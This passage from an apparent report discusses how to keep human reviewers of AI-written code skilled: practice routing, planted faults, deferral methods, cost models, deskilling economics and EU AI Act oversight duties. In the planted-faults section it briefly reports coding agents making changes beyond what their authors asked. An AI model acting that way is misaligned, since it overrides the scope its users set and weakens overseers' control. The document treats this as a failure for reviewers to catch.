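A simulator is a good replacement for live work if it reproduces the information people use and the actions they take, gives them correct feedback, and has been shown to maintain the skill they need on the real task. It may be the only option if live practice would be dangerous or if the failure people need to practice handling is too rare in live work. For example, rehearsing a total loss of the AI model is much safer on a copy of the queue than on the real one.

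An exercise can look realistic and still leave out the difficult part of the job. Airline pilots often know which emergency is coming in a training session. The 2016 audit describes a NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both in the predictable form common in training and in less predictable forms closer to what happens in flight. The study found that the pilots' practised responses might not generalise well to real flights. Similarly, reviewers who know that every case in an exercise contains a security hole would practise locating holes but not deciding whether there is one.

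Simulators are also a weak substitute when the skill depends on up-to-date knowledge of the real system. A nuclear simulator can match the plant's latest fuel load because the plant changes slowly and its owner has to keep the two aligned. A program that changes 1,000 times a day is much harder to keep up with. Reviewers learn about it partly by seeing which parts colleagues are rewriting and asking them why. Practicing on a six-month-old copy can keep reviewers good at tracing a calculation through the code while their knowledge of the current system fades.

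Code review is nevertheless easier to simulate than medicine or flying, because most of the work already happens on a screen. The company can give reviewers a private copy of the program with their usual tools and tests, and a fault will look the same as it would in a live change. The main differences are that no customer depends on the verdict, there may be no author to question and the reviewer isn't under the usual time pressure. Even so, simulated practice could plausibly replace a large share of the live cases used to keep reviewers good at finding faults, but the company should keep some live cases so that reviewers stay familiar with the current code.

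### Combining the methods for reviewers of AI-written code

The company could divide its 50 daily practice cases into 35 live changes, 12 archived changes and three planted faults, which would take about as much reviewing time as 50 live changes. If half of the archived changes contained a known fault, each reviewer would see about one archived fault a day and a planted fault every other day, instead of one of the model's mistakes every 12 days.

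This mix would give up some live practice. If each archived change were worth 0.8 of a live one, the 35 live and 12 archived changes would equal about 45 live changes, before counting the planted faults. The 0.8 ratio is invented, and the company would have to measure its own. If the ratio were only 0.2, the total would fall to about 37, and it would make sense to use fewer archived changes.

The best faults to plant are probably ones that the desk's own model has approved before, adapted to the current code so that reviewers don't recognise them. Reviewers are less likely to need practice with faults that the model always catches. The planted faults should also be of different kinds, such as wrong calculations in the billing code, missing security checks, and changes that do more than their author asked for. The last kind matters because more than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and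 colleagues had stepped in when a coding agent did more than it was asked to do.

A planted fault must never reach customers, even if the reviewer approves it. The company should keep it in a separate copy of the program and have the software block its release. The reviewer should learn the answer and get an explanation of the fault immediately after deciding. If managers punished reviewers for missing faults, reviewers might reject anything slightly unusual, which would raise the false-alarm rate and slow everybody's work.

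None of these cases prepares the team for a full outage, when it would have to choose which changes to judge. The company could practise for one by holding a half-day drill every few months, using a copy of the queue from an ordinary day. About 500 changes would arrive in that time, and the six reviewers could judge at most 96 of them. They would practise finding the urgent repairs, deciding what could wait and working without the model's help. The organiser could vary what fails to keep the drill unpredictable, for example by leaving the model running but making its verdicts unreliable on one part of the code.

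The FAA's advice against setting quotas without evidence also applies to this schedule. The split of 35, 12 and three is a starting point for a trial, and the company should change it if reviewers improve on archived and planted faults but not on judging live changes.

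## Adding practice to the deferral rule and choosing the cases

The company's mix includes 35 live practice cases a day, but an ordinary deferral rule would leave all 35 with the model. The company therefore has to change the rule, then choose which of the model's cases to give to people. Researchers have recently developed deferral methods that account for changes in human accuracy over time, but mainly changes due to fatigue rather than lack of practice.

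### Two methods for experts whose accuracy changes

Mou and colleagues replace the expert's fixed chance of being right with one that depends on the time $t$, such as a case's position in the working day. Their system defers when

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

where $m_t$ is the answer the expert would give at that time. They trained two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case, and it also takes in whether the expert got the last deferred case right.

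They tested both versions on simulated experts. For photographs, the experts' accuracy changed as that of three real people had during an annotation session. For hate speech, it followed invented curves. The table shows how often the human and the model together were right.

| Simulated expert | Standard rule | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first annotator | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
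| Photographs, second annotator | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, third annotator | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the three annotators' real answers, the recurrent version beat the standard rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance. Both versions also did better on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the weekly fatigue pattern in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart. On the photographs, most of the benefit came from learning when an expert's accuracy usually changes. The recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points without feedback on the expert's answers.

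The simulated experts' accuracy in these experiments depends only on time. The expert meant to represent improvement with practice improves just as fast if the system sends no cases, so routing cannot affect skill.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how routing affects a person's accuracy. Its method, FALCON, counts the cases the person has handled in the session, and cases the model handles leave the count unchanged. As the count grows, accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve as they tire. In one example it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. FALCON uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find a routing policy that gets as many cases as possible right over the whole session. It can save a fresh expert for cases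 that are hard for the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on sessions of 100 or 200 images from four datasets, and averaged each method's accuracy over different divisions of work between human and model. FALCON scored 74.0% on the dataset with the most categories, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three. When the experts tired very quickly, a pattern the methods had not specifically trained on, FALCON scored 71.7% and the best alternative 67.5%. All the experts were simulated, although one test used a fatigue curve from a study of real mammogram readers.

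### Why sending fewer cases can make disuse worse

Both methods tend to send fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy is falling. This makes sense if the expert is tired, because they get some rest and make fewer mistakes. But if the expert is out of practice, it could remove the cases that would restore the skill. Neither paper tests disuse, so this is an inference from how the methods work.

FALCON could not detect disuse, because it resets the count at the start of each session to represent a night's rest. In its model, a reviewer back from six months' leave starts the session as accurate as one who worked the day before. A method that tracks measured accuracy would detect the decline, but would then route cases away from the reviewer. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally to check. Those cases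 would also give the expert some practice, though that is not their purpose.

The company could tell fatigue from disuse by recording how many cases each reviewer has judged since their last break and how many days have passed since they last judged a change of the same kind. Errors that build up in the afternoon and disappear by morning suggest fatigue, while errors on the first changes of the morning, in code the reviewer hasn't touched for weeks, suggest disuse.

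FALCON's warm-up phase accounts for the value of practice on a small scale. Early in a session, handling one case makes the person more accurate on the next, so it can be worth sending them a case that the model would have judged slightly better. Extending this to months would mean carrying skill over from one session to the next.

### A rule that counts the value of practice

Let $s$ be a reviewer's current skill. Write $s_1$ for their skill afterwards if they judge the case and $s_0$ for their skill if the model does. Let $V$ be the value of a given level of skill, measured in correct future decisions, and let $\beta$, between 0 and 1, discount that value because it comes later. The total number of correct decisions is highest if the system defers when

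$$P(m=y\mid x,s)+\beta\,[V(s_1)-V(s_0)]\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

Without the middle term, this is the ordinary deferral rule. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a general version for choosing between any two ways of organising work. It adds the difference in immediate performance to the discounted difference in future value, and compares the total with the cost of switching.

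If the model is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 96%, each practice case must be worth at least 0.03 of a correct decision. A hundred practice cases would produce about three extra errors now, so they would have to prevent at least three later. For a reviewer who has slipped to 90%, each practice case must be worth at least 0.09.

The company can estimate the benefit of one practice case with the same model of learning and forgetting that it used to set the amount of practice. Suppose new reviewers need 60 changes to close half the gap between their skill and full skill, and a reviewer now judges only five deferred changes a day. That reviewer keeps about 92% of the skill gained in training and gets about 6.1% of routine changes wrong, so each practice case reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.051. One extra case improves the reviewer's accuracy on later changes by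 about 0.024 percentage points. Because the reviewer gradually forgets, and later cases would have closed some of the same gap anyway, the improvement lasts for the equivalent of about 80 deferred changes. Multiplying the improvement by those 80 changes gives a benefit of roughly 0.02 of a correct decision.

The practice case therefore fails the test if only everyday work counts. If the model is down for one working day in 100, a correct verdict during an outage would have to be worth about 26 ordinary ones to make up the difference. That ratio may be reasonable for an urgent repair to a payment system, but not for a reworded error message. The calculation relies on invented learning rates and assumes that routine practice helps with deferred changes, so the company should not treat 26 as a real threshold.

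### Published systems that come close

No published deferral system appears to include a term for how much a case helps maintain the human's skill. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, a 2020 study of antibiotic prescribing, comes close in form. Its system earns a reward for deferring to a doctor, and the designers can raise a fixed number to make it defer more often, but that number doesn't depend on how much practice the doctor has had.

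Other work accounts for human skill but addresses a different decision from whether the person or the model handles a case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains systems to improve people's knowledge of a task as well as their accuracy, and those systems choose what kind of help a person sees. In Heydari's computer model, human expertise grows through review, and the model decides which stage of a workflow should get scarce human attention.

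The closest match is the planning model by Yang and colleagues, in which a worker's skill affects which tasks they should delegate. A low-skilled worker earns 10 points for doing a training task by hand and 15 for delegating it, but doing it by hand also gives a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. With the model's discount of 0.9 per step, giving up the five points is worthwhile if becoming highly skilled adds more than about $5/(0.9\times0.3)\approx18.5$ points to the worker's later earnings.

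A worker who is already highly skilled also gives up five points by working by hand, but practice only reduces the chance of losing that skill from 5% to 1%, so high skill would have to be worth about 139 points to justify the practice. On these illustrative numbers, practicing on one case helps someone maintaining a skill much less than someone learning it, so the stakes must be higher to justify it. Yang and colleagues found that the best policy included more work by hand when they raised the reward for solving a novel problem from 100 points to 1,000.

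*Human Tool* (2026), a framework for AI agents that call on humans, lists three reasons for involving a person: they can do something the AI can't, have information it lacks, or must authorise the decision. Practice isn't among these reasons either.

### Using a quota and drawing cases at random

The company could add a fixed bonus for practice to the ordinary rule, but like a fixed penalty on delegation, it would stop working once a reviewer's skill slipped. It could also send far too many cases to reviewers. With a bonus of 0.03, hundreds of routine changes a day would qualify for review by a practised reviewer. In principle, the full rule avoids this because practice is worth less to someone who has just had plenty of it, but the company would have to estimate the value of practice accurately for each person.

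A quota is easier to manage. The company decides how many practice cases each reviewer should get in a month, and the software sends that many even if accuracy changes slightly. FALCON shows how to build a quota into a learned rule. It sets lower and upper limits on human workload, and when people get too few cases, the training procedure increases the reward for deferring until they get enough. Zhang and colleagues use the limits to control workload, not to maintain skill, but the same mechanism would do both.

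A simple rule may also perform nearly as well as a complicated one. In Heydari's simulation, a priority rule that people could understand kept nearly all the benefit of the full solution. The simulation addressed a different allocation problem, so its result is encouraging for practice quotas but not decisive.

A quota doesn't specify which cases to send to reviewers. If the software always chose the cases reviewers were most likely to get right, their results would make them look better than they are. Drawing cases at random from those the model would have kept gives an unbiased estimate of how well reviewers would do on that work, provided someone eventually establishes the right answers. Without random assignment, the company has human answers only for the cases its rule deferred. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) shows that the company can then estimate the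 effect of deferring only for cases close to the rule's cut-off. Those estimates reveal little about routine changes that the model is very confident about.

Randomness adds almost nothing to accuracy. According to *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024), the best fixed rule under a limit on expert time performs nearly as well as the best random one. With $n$ past cases, the difference on those cases is at most $1/n$, or 0.0001 for 10,000 cases. The reason to draw cases at random is to measure reviewers fairly and give them a representative sample of the work.

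### Keeping practice from overloading the queue

On an ordinary day, the desk's 30 deferred changes and 50 practice cases of all kinds take 20 of the 48 hours available. If the model became unreliable and deferred 150 changes, the total would rise to 200 cases, eight more than the team can judge in a day.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study this problem for teams that check an unreliable model. Each case sent to a person makes every case behind it wait longer, so using an expert adds more total delay when the backlog is larger. They prove that the best rule sends fewer cases to people when the queue is long and more when the model has become less reliable. If workload and unreliability together pass a certain limit, no rule can keep decisions safe without the queue growing indefinitely.

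*To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds the problem of learning how accurate the model is while cases queue for expert review. Its algorithm gets feedback on the model's accuracy only from cases it defers, after an expert has handled them. It starts with a pessimistic estimate of that accuracy, so it defers more cases until it has enough evidence. It also raises the threshold for deferring as the queue grows. The algorithm assumes that experts are always right, so it could not respond to a decline in a reviewer's skill.

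The review desk should therefore postpone practice cases first when urgent work arrives. Archived changes are the easiest to postpone because no customer is waiting for them. But a company that postpones practice whenever it is busy may never do it. It could let reviewers reschedule practice within the month, but not skip a month's quota unless they have judged enough similar deferred changes instead.

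### Choosing which cases people practise on

Ordinary deferral already sends people hard cases, but people who see only those cases can miss most of the model's mistakes. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a system sorted about 150,000 photographs from wildlife cameras and deferred 1,297 to people. The model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred and 97.8% of those it kept. At those rates, it was wrong on about 550 of the deferred photographs and roughly 3,300 of those it kept.

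Hard cases also don't teach reviewers what normal work looks like. A reviewer who sees only strange changes to the billing code may forget how ordinary ones behave, and then find it harder to recognise when something is wrong. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a framework for medical training, describes the remedy for deskilling as bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. For the billing code reviewer, that practice is mostly reviewing routine changes.

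Routine changes should therefore make up much of the practice. They are also likely to be quick to review. In the wildlife study, the researchers estimated one second for an easy photograph and five to 10 for a difficult one. But routine changes contain few faults, so reviewers who saw nothing else would get little practice at finding faults.

Sending reviewers borderline cases, which only just miss the standard for deferral, reduces accuracy the least because the reviewer is nearly as good as the model on them. But these cases resemble the ones people already receive, so they add less variety. Reviewers learn more about where the model fails from cases like those it has got wrong before. If it once approved a payment change that rounded amounts incorrectly, the company could send reviewers a larger share of new changes to rounding. This helps only with known kinds of failure, which is another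 reason to include random routine changes.

The company can choose useful cases and still measure reviewers fairly, as long as it knows how likely each case was to be selected. Suppose it judges 800 of the model's daily changes suitable for practice.

| Kind of change | Suitable changes per day | Sent for practice | Changes each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 740 | 20 | 37 |
| Similar to a past failure | 60 | 15 | 4 |

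If reviewers get 3% of the routine changes wrong and 12% of the others, a simple average over the 35 practice cases gives an error rate of 6.9%. This overstates their error rate on the 800 changes, because difficult changes make up a larger share of the sample. Counting each routine change 37 times and each of the others four times gives the correct figure of 3.7%.

Each reviewer also needs cases that suit their level. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this for junior staff, with AI help that the system gradually withdraws. An experienced reviewer doesn't need a beginner's course, but someone returning from leave might start with ordinary billing changes before moving on to ones that affect several programs.

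The software should also keep a separate record for each kind of work. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people who always hand over the same type of task first may lose one narrow skill while keeping the rest, and that there is no sure way to prevent this. A reviewer could meet the monthly quota without seeing any changes to the login system. The company could reduce this risk by prioritizing kinds of change the reviewer hasn't judged recently. No experiment has yet shown which mix of cases maintains skill best, so the 20 and 15 in the table are only a starting point.

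### Protecting the people affected by a practice case

The first safeguard is to limit the harm a wrong verdict can do. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade. The company could restrict live practice to changes it can easily undo, and release them only after checking the verdict. Reviewers would then get no live practice on the riskiest changes, so they would need to practise reviewing those with archived cases and planted faults.

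The second safeguard is an AI backstop, which uses the model's verdict to catch the reviewer's mistakes. The software hides that verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, with a short reason. If the two agree, the change proceeds. If they disagree, a second reviewer looks at the change, and the model's verdict stands unless that reviewer identifies a specific mistake in it.

The order matters because people who see a model's suggestions first may contribute less of their own, as the results of Shi and colleagues suggest. They also practise approving an answer instead of reaching one.

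The backstop differs from standard learning to defer, in which the system uses the expert's answer unchanged (*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, 2026). The backstop also greatly reduces the harm that practice can do to the person affected. If their errors are independent, a practised reviewer and the desk's model will disagree on fewer than two of the 35 live cases a day, and the model will be right in about 80% of these disagreements.

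If the company always sided with the model, the affected customers would get the same decisions as without practice routing, even if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If second reviewers settle 90% of disagreements correctly, the overall error rate falls to about 0.5%, half that of the model alone. If they settle fewer than 80% correctly, they make decisions worse, and the company should keep the model's decision. When the first reviewer is out of practice and errs 10% of the time, the second reviewer has to be right in about 92% of disagreements to be worth consulting.

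With the backstop, the left side of the practice rule should use the accuracy of the whole procedure instead of the reviewer's accuracy alone. The practice then has to make up only for the reviewers' time and any delay, not for extra mistakes.

Reviewers may take less care if they know that a backstop will catch their mistakes. The company can reduce this problem by mixing unlabelled practice cases with deferred ones, so that reviewers know any verdict may be final. It should also measure reviewers' accuracy before the backstop corrects anything, because the corrected results could look excellent even as a reviewer got steadily worse.

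Reviewers should get feedback as soon as they have decided, but the model is sometimes wrong. Telling reviewers they were wrong whenever the model disagreed would give false feedback in about one disagreement in five. It is better to show them the model's verdict immediately, then the second reviewer's explanation when it is ready. If a fault is found months later, the company can tell the reviewer about that too. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's accuracy to monitor workers, so the company should limit who sees these results and what they can use them for.

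### Whether practice is fair to the people affected

Without a backstop, practice routing is open to a serious moral objection. Suppose a hospital's model reads a certain kind of scan correctly 99% of the time and its radiologist is right 96% of the time. If the hospital gives a patient's scan to the radiologist only for practice, that patient faces a higher risk of a wrong diagnosis so that the radiologist can serve other patients better later. The patient may never benefit and may not know that the scan was used for practice.

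Teaching hospitals let trainees examine patients and perform procedures that a senior doctor would usually do better, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. Most people accept this when trainees are properly supervised and patients know who is treating them. Practice routing has a similar justification if an organisation will need its people's unaided skill.

The comparison with surgical training is weaker in other ways. A hospital's most experienced surgeon can't perform every operation, so patients treated by trainees might otherwise have to wait. A model can usually take one more case easily, so a case sent to a human for practice could usually have had the model's better decision. Future patients will certainly need surgeons, but a reviewer's unaided skill may matter only if the model fails. Surgeons also eventually have to operate on patients, while many overseers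 could practise on old cases, which puts nobody at risk.

These differences make supervision more important, and the backstop can provide it. If the final decision is at least as good as the model's, the person affected loses only some time. That matters little for a billing change that can wait an hour, but even a short delay could harm a patient with a suspected stroke. In that case, the hospital should let the radiologist practise on a copy of the scan while the model's reading goes straight to the treating doctor.

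The organisation should also be open about the arrangement and spread the extra risk fairly. It should judge the stakes by the harm to the person affected, not by that person's value to the business. If a company counted changes as low-stakes because they affect customers who pay little, those customers would bear most of the risk. Drawing at random from the suitable cases keeps the same people from bearing it repeatedly. Where the extra risk is more than trivial and no backstop can remove it, people should be able to refuse, as patients in a teaching hospital often can.

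## Calculating the cost and who pays it

A backstop can protect the customers affected by practice cases, but the company still pays for the reviewers' time and gets little in return if the model rarely fails. Some of the gains and losses also fall on reviewers, customers and other employers, which can lead a company to provide less practice than those groups would want.

### The costs and benefits at the software desk

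Fifty practice cases a day, at 15 minutes each, take 12.5 reviewer hours. Over 250 working days that comes to 3,125 hours, slightly more than one and a half full-time reviewers work in a year. If all 50 cases are live, 12,500 changes a year also wait for a person when the model could have judged them immediately.

Supervision takes time too. With a backstop, a practised reviewer and the model would disagree roughly 2.5 times a day, and reviewing those changes a second time would take about 150 hours a year. Somebody also has to select the cases, explain the mistakes and keep the archive current.

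Without a backstop, each live practice case also adds 0.03 errors on average, because even a practised reviewer makes mistakes more often than the model. Fifty practice cases a day add 375 errors a year.

The main benefit comes when the model is down. The six reviewers can then judge 192 changes a day. Out of practice, they would get about 19 of them wrong, compared with about eight in good practice, so practice avoids about 11.5 errors per outage day. If an error costs the same whenever it happens, the plan breaks even at

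$$\frac{375}{11.5}\approx 33\ \text{outage days a year}$$

That is 13% of the working year, far more downtime than most companies would accept from a supplier. Practice would have prevented only about five errors in an outage as short as the one in September 2026.

An AI backstop that removed two thirds of the extra errors would leave 125 a year and lower the break-even point to about 11 days. The backstop might remove that share if a third of the practice changes went live before the software compared the two verdicts.

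The table compares several versions of the plan. The last row uses the earlier example in which new reviewers need 60 changes to close half the skill gap, and the deferred changes count as full practice.

| Plan | Extra errors a year | Errors avoided per outage day | Outage days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 live cases, no backstop | 375 | 11.5 | 33 |
| 35 live cases and 15 archived or planted ones, no backstop | 263 | 11.5 | 23 |
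| 50 live cases, backstop removes two thirds of extra errors | 125 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 50 live cases, no backstop, deferred work already preserves most skill | 480 | 2.5 | 195 |

In the last row, reviewers would get about 6.1% of routine changes wrong without practice cases and 4.8% with them. That is an improvement of only 1.3 percentage points, so the company should find out how good its reviewers already are before it pays for more practice.

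The calculation also assumes that outages are short and separate. In a long outage, out-of-practice reviewers would recover their skill by judging changes all day. If they regained half of the skill they still lacked with every 40 changes, earlier practice would prevent at most about 21 errors in a single outage, however long it lasted. Recovery could be slower if nobody had time to tell them which verdicts were wrong.

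### What changes the answer

Errors are likely to cost more during an outage, when reviewers would be judging urgent repairs, than on practice cases. If an outage error cost ten times as much as a practice error, the first plan would break even after about three days instead of 33.

The reviewers' time is probably the largest cost, and counting only errors leaves it out. Suppose an hour of that time costs \$100, correcting an error on a practice case costs \$200, and an error during an outage costs \$5,000. Practice without a backstop then costs \$387,500 a year, including \$312,500 for the reviewers' time. It saves about \$57,600 per outage day, so it breaks even at about 6.7 outage days a year. A perfect backstop would lower that only to about 5.4 days, because it would prevent the practice errors but wouldn't reduce the reviewers' time. If an outage error also cost only \$200, practice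 without a backstop would need about 168 outage days a year to break even.

Practice hours cost less if the reviewers would otherwise have nothing useful to do. The 30 deferred changes take only 7.5 hours a day, so one person could nearly handle them alone. Unless the other five have different work, the company is already paying them mostly to be ready for an outage, and practice adds little to that cost. But a company trying to save money might dismiss them instead, and the one remaining reviewer could not judge 192 changes a day, however much they practiced.

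Practice may also help while the model is working. If it cut errors on the deferred changes from 10% to 4%, it would avoid 450 errors a year. That is more than the 375 it adds, so the plan would reduce total errors even without outages. The true benefit is probably smaller, because reviewers already get practice at deferred changes. In the example from the table's last row, practice would avoid about 96 errors a year.

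Reviewers will also catch some of the model's mistakes in the practice cases. If second reviewers settle 90% of disagreements correctly, the backstop would avoid about 58 errors a year, at roughly 56 hours of reviewing per error. That is a lot of time to spend finding ordinary mistakes, but it could be worthwhile if one of them exposed a fault that the model was repeating in hundreds of other changes.

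Simulated practice avoids the extra errors but takes more of the reviewers' time. If an archived change is worth 0.8 of a live one as practice, the company would need about 63 a day instead of 50. That would take another 780 hours a year and avoid all 375 errors, or about two hours for each error avoided. With reviewers at \$100 an hour, the extra time would cost about as much as correcting the errors, before counting the work of preparing the archive. If an archived change were worth only 0.2 of a live one, the company would need 250 a day, which is more than the reviewers could judge.

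### Why each practice case costs more as models improve

The extra errors from a practice case equal the practised reviewer's error rate, 4%, minus the model's. When the model got 3% of changes wrong, a practice case added 0.01 errors. With a model that gets 1% wrong, it adds 0.03, and with one that gets 0.1% wrong, it would add 0.039. The increase can never exceed 0.04 errors per practice case.

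The cost of the reviewer's time has no such limit. As Gan and Gan point out, working by hand gives up the speed, volume and cost advantages of full automation, and these grow as models improve. Suppose a reviewer directing coding agents now produces \$150 worth of work an hour, and could produce \$600 worth with next year's agents. An hour of unaided practice would then cost the company four times as much in lost work. Delay could also become more expensive if other agents have to wait for a change before they can build on it.

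A better model also defers fewer changes to reviewers, so the company has to make up for them with practice cases. The benefits of practice may shrink too. If the model fails half as often, practice prevents half as many errors during outages. If agents increase the desk's volume from 1,000 changes a day to 5,000, six reviewers can still judge only 192 during an outage, which is 4% of the day's changes instead of 19%.

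A company may still benefit overall if it adopts the better model and spends some of the savings on practice, as in Gan and Gan's simulation of a minimum detection rate. But every manager who reviews the budget will find the practice hours a little harder to justify.

### Which workers an employer keeps skilled

The company's calculation leaves out the value of a reviewer's skill to other employers. Reviewers take their skill with them when they change jobs, so a company may pay for practice that benefits a competitor. But a job that keeps people skilled may be easier to fill.

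Singh, Ghosh and Dai's *Managing the Human Fallback* examines both effects in a mathematical model from June 2026. A worker's skill $s$ is the share of a standard workload that the worker can complete correctly alone. The AI completes a share $\alpha$, its capability, when it works. Its reliability is the chance that it works at all. The firm chooses an engagement level $h$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the work passes through the worker. While the AI works, output is

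$$\alpha+\delta h(s-\alpha)$$

where $\delta$ measures how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, output is simply $s$. Engaging a worker who is less capable than the AI therefore lowers output now, but it can raise skill in the next period.

If workers can't change jobs, the firm involves its least skilled workers the most. They have the most to learn, and the firm avoids paying the higher wages of very skilled workers. It pays to make workers good enough to take over from the AI, but no better. It invests less in their skills when it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will need them less often. An expected rise in the AI's capability doesn't change how much it invests, because workers' skills matter to this firm only when the AI fails.

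The pattern can reverse when two firms compete for workers and pay the same wage for the same skill. Workers then prefer the firm that will build more valuable skills, so each firm has a reason to engage the people it most wants to attract. These tend to be workers whose skill is close to the AI's, because extra skill raises their future wages more and engaging them lowers output less. If the AI's skill is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.5, fully engaging a worker with a skill of 0.5 lowers output by 0.2, compared with 0.025 for a worker with a skill of 0.85.

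Competition also changes how firms respond to better AI. A more capable AI now increases engagement, under the model's assumption that workers learn more when the AI is further ahead of them. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, because workers in the model learn best from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. Engagement can therefore be highest at intermediate reliability.

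If workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, competing firms invest less in skill than a single employer would, because they can't keep the full return. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one ends up engaging its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns about 4% more per worker by using skills that its rival paid to build.

These results are theoretical, cover two periods of work, and use no data on real employers. They still suggest that a company left to itself may keep only some of its reviewers skilled, which is another reason to set a practice requirement for each reviewer.

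### The augmentation trap

Even when nobody changes jobs, the person who decides how much AI to use may not bear the cost of lost skill. Caosun and Aral model a decision-maker who sets the intensity of AI use, $u$, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of their model, AI helps experts and beginners equally. With full skill and the rate of diminishing returns both set to 1, output is

$$S+au-u^2$$

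where $S$ is the worker's current skill and $a$ is the initial boost from AI. Output jumps when the firm adopts AI, then declines as skill falls towards $1-u$. The decision-maker weighs the early gain against the later loss and chooses

$$u=\frac12\left(a-\frac{k}{k+r}\right)$$

where $k$ is the speed at which people gain and lose skill, and $r$ is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. A manager who expects to leave in three years has a higher $r$ than a worker planning a ten-year career, and so chooses more AI.

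The table applies these formulas with $a=1$ and $k=0.3$. The worker discounts the future at 10% a year and the manager at 33%. Without AI, output would stay at 1.

| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Output just after adoption | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Lifetime value to the worker (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.97 |

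In both cases output eventually falls below its starting level. The worker can still reasonably choose AI, because the early gains are worth more to them than the later loss. When the manager chooses, the worker ends up slightly worse off over a career than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this outcome the augmentation trap. Workers who choose for themselves and count all their own gains and losses can't fall into it, because they always have the option of not using AI.

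The trap can also arise when the manager and the worker have the same time horizon, because workers may value their skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job. A programmer in a city with many employers has more to lose from deskilling than the firm's accounts would show.

The loss in this example is tiny and depends on invented numbers. The model also treats a worker's welfare as equal to the value of their output, but a real worker may not receive all the gains from higher productivity, and could then be worse off than the table suggests.

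*The Capability Transfer* extends the model to a whole firm with junior and senior staff. In its baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032. By 2035 it has lost only 1.5% of its output, but 41% of its capacity to do work the AI can't cover. The dates depend on an assumed path of AI adoption, so they are not forecasts, but the simulation illustrates why an annual budget can hide the problem. The savings appear immediately, while much of the loss never shows up in output. The paper also estimates that workers paid 93% of the cost of building the skills the AI replaces.

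At the software desk, a manager who cancelled practice would free 3,125 hours in the first year. If the model failed badly three years later, that manager might have moved on, leaving reviewers and customers to deal with the consequences. *The Augmentation Trap Model*, a University of Duisburg-Essen summary of the research, therefore recommends judging performance over longer periods. The company could also include reviewers' unaided skill in the manager's targets.

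Some employers already act voluntarily. Singh, Ghosh and Dai cite a report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. They also cite a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Aouad and colleagues suggest remedial training, or small obstacles to using AI that encourage people to make more effort themselves.

### Whether regulators should require practice

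One argument for regulation is that skilled people are partly a shared resource. A firm that trains reviewers may lose them to a rival that doesn't, and requiring all firms to train reviewers would remove the rival's cost advantage. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues more broadly that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent years developing their judgement, and that the conditions that produced them are eroding.

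Customers and patients bear much of the harm when overseers fail, and they usually can't check whether an organisation has kept enough skilled people before relying on it. If several AI providers fail at once, many organisations will need skilled people at the same moment and won't be able to borrow them from one another. A company deciding only for itself has little reason to give these harms full weight.

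These arguments support a duty to keep overseers competent, but they don't establish how much practice the law should require. In the models discussed earlier, the desk's reviewers need to handle between 7% and 89% of the work to stay at a 4% error rate, depending on how quickly skill fades. A legal quota of 10% could therefore be too low to help one organisation and higher than another needs.

A fixed quota could outlast the reason for it. If models improved until people no longer added information, and a reliable backup could cover outages, the law would still make organisations send cases to people. Without a backstop, some patients or customers would get worse decisions as a result. Organisations could also meet the quota with easy cases that teach people nothing. The FAA had similar doubts about quotas for manual flying, though both aviation and nuclear regulators set minimum amounts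 of recent work.

A regulator could instead require organisations to name the failures they rely on people to handle, and show that those people can handle them unaided. Each organisation could then choose between live cases, simulators and other training. This rule would be harder to enforce than a quota of cases, because the regulator would have to judge whether the tests were realistic. A quota may be a reasonable fallback where good tests don't exist and mistakes could be catastrophic, provided the regulator revises it as evidence comes in.

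### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act takes the more flexible approach. For systems it classes as high-risk, it assigns oversight duties to both the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

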